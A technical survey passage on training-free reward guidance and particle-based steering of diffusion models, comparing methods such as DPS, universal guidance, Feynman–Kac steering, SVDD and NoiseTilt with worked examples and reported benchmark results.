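*Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Bansal, Chu and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to complicated networks such as object detectors. It uses a loss, the negative of a reward, which is low when a network's output for the image matches a target. Its forward guidance evaluates the loss at the denoised estimate and adds the gradient to the predicted noise, much as DPS does.

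Forward guidance sometimes produced realistic images that missed the target. A larger guidance scale made sampling unstable, because the image left the region of plausible images faster than the diffusion model could correct it. Bansal and colleagues therefore added backward guidance, which searches for a change Δ to the denoised estimate that lowers the loss, using several steps of gradient descent on the estimate alone. It then adjusts the predicted noise so that x_t agrees with the changed estimate:

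ε̃ = ε − √(a_t/(1 − a_t)) · Δ

These descent steps do not pass through the diffusion model, so each takes less computation. But J no longer filters them, and backward guidance favors matching the target over realism.

Many guided images also had artefacts that a smaller guidance scale did not remove. The remedy was self-recurrence. After each step from x_t to x_{t−1}, the sampler adds just enough fresh noise to return to noise level t,

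x_t′ = √(a_t/a_{t−1}) · x_{t−1} + √(1 − a_t/a_{t−1}) · ε′

and takes the guided step again, k times in all. The diffusion model can then repair the image several times at the same noise level, but the number of function evaluations also grows k-fold.

Bansal and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion with a segmentation network (which labels every pixel), a face recogniser, an object detector and CLIP (which measures how well an image matches a text). Forward guidance was enough for Stable Diffusion. With an unconditional ImageNet model and an object detector, forward guidance alone produced the wrong objects or misplaced objects, and backward guidance corrected this. CLIP also steered the ImageNet model to art styles far from its training photographs. If the prior never produces such pictures, the reward-tilted distribution gives them zero probability too, so the sampler cannot have been following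 it.

The evidence consists of example pictures without scores. The settings varied greatly between rewards. The number of repetitions k ranged from 2 for faces to 10 for segmentation on Stable Diffusion, and the constant in the guidance scale was 6 for artistic style and 20,000 for faces. Users can therefore change the reward without training anything, but they have to retune the sampler. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) applies the method beyond images, to MatterGen, a diffusion model that generates crystal structures.

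### The reward of an average completion

The exact noisy likelihood averages exp(r/β) over everything that x_t could still become. DPS averages the completions first and applies the reward once, to the result:

- exact: log E[exp(r(x₀)/β) | x_t]
- DPS: r(E[x₀ | x_t])/β

A Gaussian example shows how much this can matter. Let the prior be N(0, 1) and the noise variance 1, and suppose that someone has measured the clean value x₀ with an error of variance 0.1 and obtained y. The reward is the log-likelihood of the measurement, r(x)/β = −(y − x)²/0.2. Given x_t, the finished output has mean x_t/2 and variance 0.5. The measurement can therefore differ from the denoised estimate for two reasons: the finished output may differ from the estimate, and the measurement has its own error. The variances add up to 0.6, and the exact gradient is

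½ · (y − x_t/2) / 0.6

DPS treats the estimate as if it were the finished output, so only the measurement error remains:

½ · (y − x_t/2) / 0.1

The DPS gradient is six times too strong. At x_t = 0 and y = 1, for example, it is 5 instead of 0.83. The factor depends on the noise level:

| Noise variance | Exact variance of y given x_t | Variance in DPS | DPS gradient ÷ exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
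| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.1 | 10.9 |

The error changes with the noise level, so no single guidance scale can correct it. If a random sampler with very small steps follows the DPS gradient all the way from high noise, its samples fit the measurement too closely and vary too little. Their mean is almost exactly y and their variance is 0.05. The correct distribution has a mean of 0.91y, because the prior pulls the answer towards 0, and a variance of 0.091.

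For a linear reward and a Gaussian prior, the DPS gradient equals the exact one. With r(x)/β = 2x, the exact logarithm is 2x̂₀ plus twice the variance of the completions, and this variance does not depend on x_t. The gradients differ for other priors. For example, suppose the model produces only −1 and +1, the reward is the same, and q is the probability that x_t will become +1. The DPS gradient is 4∇q, but the exact one is 1.9∇q at q = 0.5 and 8.4∇q at q = 0.1. DPS guidance is therefore about twice as strong as it should be when the two outcomes are equally likely, and about half as strong when the better outcome has a 10% chance.

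The DPS gradient can differ from the exact gradient for two reasons. First, the reward of the average output can differ from the average reward. With a reward of x², for example, the model with outputs −1 and +1 needs no guidance, but DPS still pushes the sample towards the nearer output. Second, the average reward can differ from the soft value. This second difference accounts for the whole error in the measurement example. The average reward there is the reward of the average output minus a constant, so its gradient is six times too strong, like that of DPS.

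One could draw several completions and average exp(r/β) over them. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) analysed this in *Are we really tilting?* for Gaussian priors, mixtures of Gaussians and quadratic rewards. With a finite number of completions, the samples are still too tightly packed within each cluster, and the guidance fails to pick out the clusters with high reward. The measurement example shows why, since the estimated gradient with a single completion is on average the same as that of DPS and approaches the exact one only as the number of completions grows. To correct this, Dandapanthula and Boffi weaken the reward on a schedule during sampling and choose the best of several finished samples, which often approximately recovers the tilted distribution.

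In 2023, Jiaming Song and colleagues proposed a quicker substitute, which adds Gaussian noise to the denoised estimate several times and averages over the results. This suits the one-dimensional example, where the completions are Gaussian, but it works less well for images. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all the noisy copies lie on a thin shell around the estimate, and that shell may contain none of the model's plausible completions.

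### Classifiers trained on clean images

For a classifier trained on clean images, the denoised estimate is an imperfect input, but a noisy image is much worse. In *GradCheck*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of noise on small synthetic images, each showing one of four sports balls on a white background. A classifier trained on clean images was 99.2% accurate on clean images but 26.65% accurate on noisy ones from all stages of the noising process, where guessing would give 25%. A classifier of the same design trained on noisy images reached 64.1%, which is a good result because no visible structure remains in the noisiest third.

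They then guided a diffusion model with each classifier. The guiding gradients of the noise-trained classifier pointed in similar directions from one step to the next, while those of the clean-trained one were almost at right angles, as random directions in a high-dimensional space would be. The classifier that steered the samples also judged them:

| Guiding classifier | Input | Adam | Samples in target class | FID |
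|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained | noisy image | no | 96.9% | 26.6 |
| Clean-trained | noisy image | no | 15.6% | 126.5 |
| Clean-trained | denoised estimate | no | 39.1% | 103.3 |
| Clean-trained | noisy image | yes | 15.6% | 127.5 |
| Clean-trained | denoised estimate | yes | 85.9% | 24.3 |

Adam is a standard optimisation algorithm that averages gradients over successive steps and rescales them. It did not help when the gradients carried no information, but it helped greatly once the classifier received the denoised estimate. The same two changes lowered the noise-trained classifier's accuracy to 78.1%. Each row comes from only 64 images, so small differences in FID mean little.

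### Adversarial gradients

Even a classifier that recognises the denoised estimate correctly may supply a poor gradient. In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on clean photographs, to guide an ImageNet diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird". In a run where the guidance failed, the classifier's loss still fell low. They attribute the failure to adversarial gradients, which alter the image as an adversarial attack would.

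They also followed the gradients of several classifiers for 1000 steps from a random background, without a diffusion model. A noise-trained classifier produced recognisable traces of a cock or a goldfinch, but ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable. Their explanation is that training on noisy images smooths a classifier. If a loss never exceeds C in absolute value, its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ can change by at most about 0.8·C/σ per unit of distance in the input. This limit doesn't apply to a network trained on clean images, so a tiny change in the input can change its output sharply.

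Shen and colleagues argue that this lack of smoothness also slows sampling. A deterministic sampler approximates a continuous path with a finite number of steps, and their upper bound on the resulting error grows with the sharpness of the guidance. A larger upper bound does not prove a larger error, so the argument only makes slower convergence plausible. They illustrate the argument with FreeDoM, another method that applies a reward to the denoised estimate. With 50 steps, FreeDoM could not turn faces to the left when the unguided faces mostly looked to the right.

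They propose a remedy for each problem. Against adversarial gradients, they shift, resize, recolour or partly cover the denoised estimate at random, and average the gradient over the altered copies. A misleading gradient that depends on exact pixel values should then largely cancel out. Against slow convergence, they use the Polyak step size, which replaces the gradient g by

(‖ε(x_t, t)‖ / ‖g‖²) · g

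times a constant, so that the sample moves further where the gradient is small.

Both remedies together, added to FreeDoM, improved every score in a test on portraits. The test used 1000 targets of each kind and 100 sampling steps. Lower is better throughout:

| Method | Segmentation: distance from target / FID | Sketch: distance from target / FID | Text: distance from target / FID |
|---|---|---|---|
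| Universal guidance | 2247 / 39.9 | 52.2 / 47.2 | 12.1 / 44.3 |
| FreeDoM | 1657 / 38.7 | 34.2 / 52.2 | 11.2 / 46.1 |
| FreeDoM with both remedies | 1576 / 33.3 | 30.4 / 41.3 | 10.7 / 41.3 |

Universal guidance does poorly here partly because the test allowed only one repetition per step. With five repetitions on ImageNet, it had a CLIP score of 25.7, close to FreeDoM's 25.9, while the two remedies reached 27.7. Shen and colleagues computed these scores with a larger version of CLIP than the one used to steer the samples. This offers some protection against adversarial images, though the two versions may share weaknesses.

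In a test on human motion, Shen and colleagues used the new step size without the other remedy, because the reward was a formula for reaching a target and avoiding an obstacle, with no neural network to exploit. For the prompt "walking", the squared distance from the target fell from 1.64 with FreeDoM to 0.43, and the obstacle penalty fell from 7.55 to 0.31. They acknowledge that their method still takes more function evaluations than guidance with trained conditions, because only training can remove adversarial gradients completely.

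### Averaging the gradient over steps

The results with Adam in *GradCheck* suggested another fix, which is to combine the gradients of successive steps so that their errors partly cancel. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* that a plain moving average worked better than Adam. At each step the sampler keeps 99% of the previous average and adds 1% of the new gradient. The average starts at zero, so the guidance is weak at first, when the denoised estimate is least reliable.

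They tested this on small face photographs from CelebA, with "female" as the target class. The accuracy of a classifier trained on clean images fell to chance before the noising process was a quarter complete. Applying the classifier to the denoised estimate restored much of its accuracy, but its gradients remained less stable than those of a noise-trained classifier. With the moving average added, the FID against real images of the target class was 13.9, better than the noise-trained classifier achieved at any guidance scale. On a three-class version of the sports-ball pictures, the share of samples in the target class rose from 29.6% without guidance to 91.1%. With larger face images and a diffusion model trained by others, it exceeded 99%. They again used the guiding classifier to measure these shares, but the class-specific FID, which doesn't depend on that classifier, also improved in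 both tests.

In *Adaptive Moments Are Surprisingly Effective for Plug-and-Play Diffusion Sampling*, Belardi, Lovelace and colleagues (2026) returned to Adam and tested it on harder problems. For every pixel, the sampler keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. It corrects both averages for starting at zero, then guides with m/√v. A pixel therefore receives little guidance if its gradient keeps changing sign, and more if the gradient is steady. Dividing by √v also removes most of the information about the gradient's size, so the strength of the guidance no longer comes from Bayes' rule.

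Belardi and colleagues found that when DPS reconstructed ImageNet photographs from copies with one sixteenth of the resolution in each direction, successive guiding gradients pointed in opposing directions for most of the run. With Adam, they mostly pointed in similar directions. The perceptual distance from the original photograph (LPIPS, where lower is better) fell from 0.30 to 0.27, and the FID from 35.6 to 30.2, with hardly any extra time. More elaborate methods lost their advantage over plain DPS on this task. Universal guidance with four inner descent steps had a better LPIPS than plain DPS at a quarter of the resolution (0.15 against 0.19), but a slightly worse one at a sixteenth (0.31 against 0.30). One of the elaborate methods matched the tiny input image more closely than DPS did but reconstructed the photograph less well, which suggests that a very close fit can do harm when the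 measurement contains so little information.

Steering by class label was much harder. Belardi and colleagues evaluated the samples with three classifiers they had not used for steering. They chose the settings by image quality because choosing them by accuracy had encouraged adversarial examples.

| Guidance on ImageNet | Measure | Held-out accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained classifier, DPS | target among top 10 classes | 0.8–1.2% | 43.0 |
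| Clean-trained classifier, DPS with Adam | target among top 10 classes | 7.6–9.2% | 52.8 |
| Noise-trained classifier | target ranked first | 51.0–63.4% | 30.8 |
| Noise-trained classifier with Adam | target ranked first | 68.1–84.2% | 29.6 |

With 1000 classes, guessing puts the target among the top ten 1% of the time, so DPS alone did no better than chance. Adam made a real improvement but worsened the FID, and the result was still far below what a noise-trained classifier achieved on a stricter measure. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, Adam raised the accuracy of DPS by about ten percentage points, while the FID rose from 32.3 to 58.0. The success with faces and sports balls therefore does not carry over to a task with many similar classes, where training on noisy images still makes a very large difference.

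### An unbiased estimate of a different gradient

Averaging over steps reduces the noise in the guidance but leaves the approximation behind DPS in place. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Steepest Guidance*, address the approximation by changing the goal. The exact gradient is hard to estimate because it contains the logarithm of an average, and the logarithm of a sample average is biased. They guide instead with the gradient of the average reward,

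λσ_t² · ∇E[r(x₀) | x_t]

where λ sets the strength. At each moment this is the direction that raises the expected reward fastest for a given departure from the model's own steps. It contains no logarithm, so a sample average can estimate it without bias.

The estimate takes a simple form when noising adds Gaussian noise of variance s. The sampler draws k completions x₀⁽¹⁾, …, x₀⁽ᵏ⁾ of the current state and computes

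(1/k) · Σ r(x₀⁽ⁱ⁾) · (x₀⁽ⁱ⁾ − x̂₀) / s

On average, this moves the sample towards high-reward completions and away from low-reward ones. It needs only the values of the reward, so it works even for rewards without a gradient, such as the size of an image file, and it requires no backpropagation through the diffusion model. The estimate is unbiased only if the reward is an ordinary average over outputs and the completions are exact samples. Exact completions take too much computation in practice, and the approximate ones that Takakura and colleagues use introduce some bias.

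An unbiased estimate of this gradient does not lead to the reward-tilted distribution either. In the measurement example, the average reward has the same gradient as DPS, so with λ = 1/β and the reward as defined there, steepest guidance is also six times too strong. Takakura and colleagues saw a similar effect with a prior of two equal clusters at −3 and 3 and a reward of 10 for every positive output. Estimating the exact guidance from a few completions sometimes led to the wrong cluster. Steepest guidance led to the right cluster, but its samples were not distributed correctly within it. A regularised version came close to the correct distribution by adding a multiple of the model's own score, which pulls samples back towards the prior, and increasing the noise in each step.

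They also tested steepest guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, drawing four or eight completions at a time. For a portrait of a golden-yellow lion, the average score on ImageReward, a learned model of human preferences, rose from −0.39 to 0.86 on Stable Diffusion. SVDD, which selects among candidate steps instead of shifting them, reached 0.68. On FLUX the score rose from 0.05 to 1.66, compared with 0.92 for SVDD. Each average covers only 32 images and measures the same reward that steered the samples. The comparison did not include DPS. In another test, they steered towards blue images and used ImageReward only to evaluate the images. At similar levels of blueness, the regularised version had a higher ImageReward score than the plain one.

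## Feynman–Kac steering, which selects among parallel samples by reward

Selection methods let the base model generate several samples as usual and use the reward to choose among them, whereas guidance changes the path of a single sample. Selection methods need only the reward's value, not its gradient.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N generates N finished outputs independently, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward. It takes N complete runs of the sampler and N reward evaluations to produce one output. But *CoDe* (Singh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) cites several results showing that best-of-N gains almost as much reward as any method could at the same divergence from the base model.

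That divergence has a simple formula. Let F(x) be the share of the base model's outputs that have a lower reward than x, and suppose that no two outputs tie. An output wins if it is among the N samples and the other N − 1 all score lower, so the density of winners is

q(x) = N · F(x)^(N−1) · p(x)

The divergence KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log N + (N − 1) · log F(x) over the winners. For a winner, F(x) is the largest of N uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of that largest number averages −1/N. Therefore

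KL(q ‖ p) = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula gives about 1.84 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1000. Ties can only reduce the divergence, so in general the formula is an upper bound. Since F(x) is at most 1, best-of-N can't make any output more than N times as likely as it was under the prior. If one image in 10,000 shows what the user wants, best-of-16 will find such an image in at most 16 of 10,000 attempts.

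Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the outputs, so it doesn't sample from the reward-tilted distribution. Doubling every reward would change that distribution but not which output is selected. Importance sampling instead picks one of the N outputs at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r(x)/β), and becomes exact as N grows. Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis showed in 2018 that it needs roughly exp(KL(π ‖ p)) samples, which is about 22,000 for a divergence of 10.

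### Selecting before the samples are finished

Most of this work goes into samples that were never going to score well. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, drop such samples early and use the freed computation to continue better ones. Their method, Feynman–Kac steering, is a form of sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical technique that follows a random process with a population of weighted samples. It works as follows:

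1. Start k particles from independent noise and run the ordinary sampler to the first checkpoint.
2. Apply the reward to each particle's denoised estimate, as a guess at its final reward.
3. Turn the guesses into positive weights, called potentials.
4. Draw k particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Some particles now have several copies and others have none.
5. Continue every copy with fresh random noise to the next checkpoint, and repeat from step 2. At the end, use the true reward of the finished outputs.

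Step 5 requires a random sampler, since identical copies would stay identical under a deterministic one. The method leaves the base model's steps unchanged and uses only the reward's value, to compute the weights. It therefore also works for diffusion language models, where no gradient with respect to the states exists because the states are words.

The product of the potentials along any path that ends in x must equal exp(r(x)/β). Each resampling multiplies a path's probability by its potential at that checkpoint, so after the last one, the path has its original probability times the product of all its potentials. If the condition holds, the finished outputs have the intended density, proportional to p(x) · exp(r(x)/β). Otherwise, the reward could count several times. For example, weighting by exp(estimated reward/β) at each of five checkpoints would have about the same effect as dividing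 β by five.

Many potentials satisfy the condition. The difference potential uses the change in the estimated reward since the previous checkpoint:

G = exp((new estimate − old estimate)/β)

If the estimate for pure noise is 0, the intermediate estimates cancel in the product of the potentials, and only the true final reward remains. A particle with estimates of 0.5 and 0.8 and a final reward of 1.2 has potentials of exp(0.5/β), exp(0.3/β) and exp(0.4/β), whose product is exp(1.2/β). If an early estimate was too high, a later potential below 1 corrects for it.

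The max potential uses the highest reward estimate a particle has had so far, and the last potential divides out the excess weight. Singhal and colleagues introduced the max potential because the difference potential does not favour a particle that reaches the maximum reward early and stays there. With four particles on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the max potential gave an average score of 0.616 on GenEval, which tests objects, counts, colours and positions, against 0.578 for the difference potential. It also made the particles more alike, because it favours those with the highest estimates again at every checkpoint.

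### One resampling with four particles

Suppose that four particles have log-weights of 0, 0, 1 and 2. Their weights add up to 12.1, and dividing by this sum gives the selection probabilities:

| Log-weight | Weight | Selection probability | Expected copies | Chance of disappearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 71% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 71% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 36% |
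| 2 | 7.39 | 0.61 | 2.44 | 2% |

The effective sample size measures how evenly the weight is spread across the particles. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities, so it equals 4 when all four weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. Here it is about 2.3. On average, 2.2 of the four original particles have at least one copy after resampling.

This is a mild case. Singhal and colleagues used β = 0.1 with ImageReward, a learned model of human preferences whose scores they say range from −2 to 2. With this β, a difference of only 0.2 in estimated reward produces a log-weight difference of 2.

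### Small steered models against larger ones

In their main experiment, Singhal and colleagues used ImageReward to steer four versions of Stable Diffusion. They used four particles, 100 sampling steps and the max potential, resampled every 20 steps, and returned the finished image with the highest reward. For comparison, they ran best-of-4 and a version of the largest model, SDXL, that others had fine-tuned on human preferences with the DPO algorithm. They did not use HPS, another preference score, for steering.

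| Model | Sampling | GenEval | ImageReward | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (0.8 billion parameters) | one sample | 0.510 | 0.372 | 0.253 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | best-of-4 | 0.617 | 0.888 | 0.263 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | steered | 0.629 | 1.006 | 0.268 |
| SDXL (2.6 billion parameters) | one sample | 0.557 | 0.871 | 0.289 |
| SDXL, fine-tuned | one sample | 0.581 | 0.859 | 0.296 |
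| SDXL | best-of-4 | 0.635 | 1.236 | 0.296 |
| SDXL | steered | 0.649 | 1.298 | 0.302 |

The small steered model followed prompts better than the fine-tuned SDXL, which is three times its size. It also took less time per image than SDXL, 9.1 seconds against 11.5. But it scored below even the base SDXL on HPS, the held-out reward, so its lead in ImageReward is partly because steering used ImageReward to select the images. Best-of-4 sampling alone gave the small model about 90% of the GenEval gain it got from steering. Steering also improved the fine-tuned SDXL's GenEval score from 0.581 to 0.676.

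Singhal and colleagues also guided Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the gradient of ImageReward. The ImageReward score rose from 0.187 to 0.668, but HPS stayed at 0.245 and GenEval barely changed, which suggests that gradient guidance exploited the reward model. Feynman–Kac steering with four particles raised all three scores and took 8.1 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for gradient guidance.

Selecting among samples during generation helped much more when the wanted property was rare. In a red-teaming test, which deliberately searches for harmful outputs, Singhal and colleagues steered two text diffusion models towards toxic language and checked the results with a second classifier. One of the models, MDLM, starts from fully masked text and fills in the words step by step. The classifier rated 1.9% of MDLM's texts as toxic without steering, 10.8% with best-of-8 and 48.3% with eight steered particles.

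The other model, SSD-LM, represents words as continuous numbers, so it also allows gradient guidance. Guidance made 22.6% of its texts toxic but raised their perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts them, from 23.2 to 40.3. Steering with eight particles made 29.7% toxic at a perplexity of 23.9, so the texts stayed about as fluent as before.

### Many particles and few

A theorem by Pierre Del Moral and Laurent Miclo guarantees that, for any potentials satisfying the product condition, the distribution of the particles converges to the reward-tilted distribution as their number grows. This holds however poor the intermediate estimates are; better estimates only reduce the number of particles needed. In diffusion posterior sampling, by contrast, an error in the denoised estimate permanently changes the distribution of the outputs. The guarantee applies only to the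 whole population of particles. Returning just the particle with the highest reward, as in the image experiments, favours high rewards more than the tilted distribution does.

Image models rarely run with more than a few particles, because each one takes a full share of memory and computation. Two later groups repeated the comparison with best-of-N on images: Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. In most of their tests, Feynman–Kac steering did worse on GenEval:

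| Test by | Model | Samples | Best-of-N | Feynman–Kac steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4 | 0.524 | 0.546 |
| Singhal and colleagues | SDXL | 4 | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4 | 0.539 | 0.530 |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 8 | 0.563 | 0.568 |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | SDXL | 4 | 0.630 | 0.614 |
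| Wang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4 | 0.599 | 0.553 |
| Wang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 0.670 | 0.630 |

The advantage is therefore small at best on images, but it has been clearer on text. When Wang and colleagues steered MDLM towards low perplexity with 48 samples, best-of-N reached a perplexity of 44.1 and Feynman–Kac steering reached 36.7.

Loss of diversity is one likely reason for the poor results on images. If all four final particles descend from the same ancestor, the final selection is among four variants of one image, whereas best-of-4 selects among four independent images. Gourabathina and colleagues found that in four-particle runs with β = 0.1, an average of 1.17 of the four ancestors survived only two resamplings.

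More particles do not necessarily prevent this. *Interacting Particle Guidance for Sampling Reward-Tilted Generative Priors* (Kalaivanan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Feynman–Kac correctors, a related method that combines reward gradients with resampling. The test used 16 particles to fill in the missing right half of cat photographs. The best of the 16 completions matched the original no better than the average one, because all 16 were nearly identical.

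Another weakness is that early reward estimates are unreliable. Gourabathina and colleagues generated eight images per prompt without resampling and ranked them during sampling by the reward of the denoised estimate. After 10 of 100 steps, the top half of the ranking contained 53.7% of the images that later passed the GenEval test, compared with 50% expected by chance. After 80 steps, the share was 67.9%. Early resampling therefore discards particles almost at random, but by the time the estimates improve, the sampler has already settled the coarse features of the image. The product condition can correct a wrong estimate only if the better particles have not already been discarded.

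Selection can only copy samples that the base model generates. If the prompt asks for a blue bird and a yellow canary, and all four particles are turning into pictures of a single bird, reweighting them can't add the second. The fresh noise after each resampling may still add it, but the reward doesn't influence that noise.

### Steps that already take account of the reward

The twisted diffusion sampler, which Luhuan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets the reward influence the steps themselves. Each particle draws its next state from a proposal, a step guided much as in diffusion posterior sampling, but the weights now correct for the guidance:

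weight = potential · (probability density of the step under the model) / (its density under the proposal)

For example, if the model's step is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, guidance might move the mean to 1. When a particle lands at 1, its weight is multiplied by the density ratio exp(−1/2), about 0.61, because guidance makes this step more likely than the model does. With this correction, the particles still converge to the tilted distribution as their number grows, even if the guidance is inaccurate.

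The quality of the guidance still matters with few particles. Singhal and colleagues used the twisted diffusion sampler with four particles to steer an unconditional ImageNet model towards a given class. The finished images had an average class probability of 0.59. The average rose to 0.88 when a classifier trained on noisy images supplied both the guidance and the intermediate rewards.

The ideal proposal multiplies the probability of each next state by its noisy likelihood. This is the exact steered sampler, and Wang and colleagues show that it gives all particles the same weight, so resampling is unnecessary. Their method, TRI-TSMC, trains a small network to approximate this proposal over several rounds. In each round, it generates particles with the current network, weights them by how far they still differ from the target, and trains the network to make the heavily weighted paths more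 likely.

This training would be unstable if a few particles held most of the weight. TRI-TSMC therefore raises the weights to a power between 0 and 1, choosing the power so that the new distribution stays within a fixed KL divergence of the current one. For example, a power of ½ changes the log-weights 0, 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, which raises the effective sample size from 2.3 to 3.3.

On MDLM, three rounds of TRI-TSMC with 16 particles each lowered the perplexity to 29.8, compared with 36.7 for Feynman–Kac steering with 48 particles. The texts also became more repetitive, with the share of distinct three-word sequences falling from 0.89 to 0.83. Grammatical acceptability improved greatly, but the reward for TRI-TSMC included a grammar score and the reward for Feynman–Kac steering did not. The network is specific to one reward, so a new reward requires new rounds of training.

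SVDD, which Xiner Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, chooses among the base model's own proposals at every step. In its simplest version, the sampler draws N possible next states from the current one, applies the reward to their denoised estimates and continues from the best. As Singh and colleagues point out, this is best-of-N applied to single steps. Each choice can increase the path's divergence from the prior by at most log N − (N − 1)/N. For N = 4 that is 0.64 per step, or as much as 63 over 99 steps, compared with 0.64 in total for best-of-4 on finished images. SVDD can therefore reach outputs that the base model hardly ever produces, but it can also move very far from the prior.

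In the tests by Gourabathina and colleagues, SVDD scored 0.475 on GenEval with Stable Diffusion 1.4, only slightly above the unsteered model's 0.453, despite using 396 reward evaluations per image. States one step apart differ little, so errors in the estimated reward can easily determine which one is selected. The CoDe method of Singh and colleagues runs each candidate for several steps before choosing one. On a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, it obtained high rewards with far fewer candidates than best-of-N.

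### Better information about the final reward

Particles in Feynman–Kac steering learn nothing from earlier runs. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, store all runs for a task in a tree whose nodes are noisy states and whose branches are sampling steps. Each new run has four stages:

- **Selection:** starting from the root, move repeatedly to one of the stored next states, with probabilities proportional to exp(estimated soft value/β).
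- **Expansion:** on reaching a state that has few branches for its number of visits, draw a new next state from the base model.
- **Rollout:** continue from there to a finished output with the ordinary sampler.
- **Backup:** evaluate the true reward and update the soft value of every state on the path.

The backup replaces a state's value with β times the logarithm of the average of exp(value/β) over its branches. Early decisions then rely on the rewards of finished outputs instead of blurry denoised estimates. As the number of runs grows, the samples converge to the tilted distribution.

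A greedy variant always follows the most promising branch, with a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. On text-to-image generation, it matched the rewards of best-of-N with as little as one-fifth of the computation. But the tree's values become informative only after many runs. In tests by Gourabathina and colleagues with a budget of about four images, the greedy variant scored 0.522 on GenEval, below best-of-4's 0.539.

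Gourabathina and colleagues designed their method, TRAILMIX, for such small budgets. At each checkpoint, it finishes a rough copy of every particle in eight coarse steps and scores this preview instead of the denoised estimate. It also adapts the strength of the selection, using the largest β at which the weighted average reward of the previews reaches a target. Suppose four previews have rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, these rewards are the log-weights from the earlier example, and their weighted average is 1.44. If the target is 1, β can rise to about 2.9, which increases the effective sample size from 2.3 to 3.7.

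With four particles, TRAILMIX matched best-of-8's GenEval score of 0.563 using 928 network runs instead of 1600. An average of 1.95 ancestors survived, compared with 1.17 at a fixed β of 0.1. But with two particles, it did worse than best-of-2. Because β varies by prompt and the previews are approximate, Gourabathina and colleagues do not claim that the images follow a particular tilted distribution.

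### Moving particles instead of replacing them

Interacting particle guidance avoids the loss of diversity by not resampling. Where sequential Monte Carlo would give particles more weight, this method adds a velocity that moves other particles towards them. The added velocity has to raise the density of particles in each region at the same rate at which their weights would have grown. Finding it exactly requires solving a partial differential equation at every moment, so Kalaivanan and colleagues approximate the solution by a sum of smooth functions centred on the particles. With 16 particles, each step then requires solving only 16 linear equations, which adds almost nothing to the running time.

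The method was tested on reconstructing the backbones of 15 proteins from noisy measurements of 3% of the distances between their residues. A structure counted as designable if an amino-acid sequence designed for it was predicted to fold into nearly the same shape. With 16 particles, one version of interacting particle guidance found at least one designable structure for each of the 15 proteins, and Feynman–Kac correctors did so for 7.

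Interacting particle guidance and Feynman–Kac correctors had similar average errors, at 7.5 and 8.1 ångströms. The best of the 16 structures had an average error of 1.2 ångströms with interacting particle guidance, but 8.1 with Feynman–Kac correctors, whose 16 structures were nearly identical. However, interacting particle guidance needs the gradient of the reward, and may fail to move particles between widely separated groups of outputs when that gradient is weak. Resampling can instead copy a particle from the better group.

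## Noise-tilted sampling, which puts the reward gradient into the random noise

Guidance moves the mean of each random step, whereas selection leaves the steps unchanged. In *NoiseTilt*, Hwang, Min and colleagues (2026) argue that moving the mean damages quality because it takes the half-finished sample to states unlike those the diffusion model was trained on. Their method keeps the model's mean and puts the reward gradient into the random noise instead.

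### Typical noise

An ordinary sampling step adds noise σ_t · z to the mean μ. Computing (next state − μ)/σ_t recovers z, which is standard Gaussian noise in an unguided run. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) adds λ times a reward gradient g to the mean, so the same calculation gives z + (λ/σ_t) · g. The gradient usually has spatial structure, which makes the sum no longer look like Gaussian noise.

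When N is large, a vector of N independent standard Gaussian numbers almost always has a length close to √N. The image model FLUX works with 65,536 numbers in these tests, so the length of its noise vectors is about 256, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The vector of zeros has the highest probability density, but a sampler will practically never draw it, as Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026) point out in *STRESSDREAM*. Nearly all draws fall in a thin region called the typical set, and noise from this set is called typical noise.

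A vector can have the right length without being typical noise. For example, a smooth pattern of stripes can have a length of exactly 256, but Hwang and colleagues show that a pretrained model turns such structured vectors into badly distorted images.

### Whitening the gradient

NoiseTilt starts from the same gradient as DPS, that of the reward at the denoised estimate. An operation called whitening turns it into a vector w that resembles typical noise. The sampler then mixes w with fresh Gaussian noise ε:

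next state = μ + σ_t · (√ρ · w + √(1 − ρ) · ε)

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the guidance strength. The mixture uses square roots so that it would be a standard Gaussian vector if w were an independent standard Gaussian vector.

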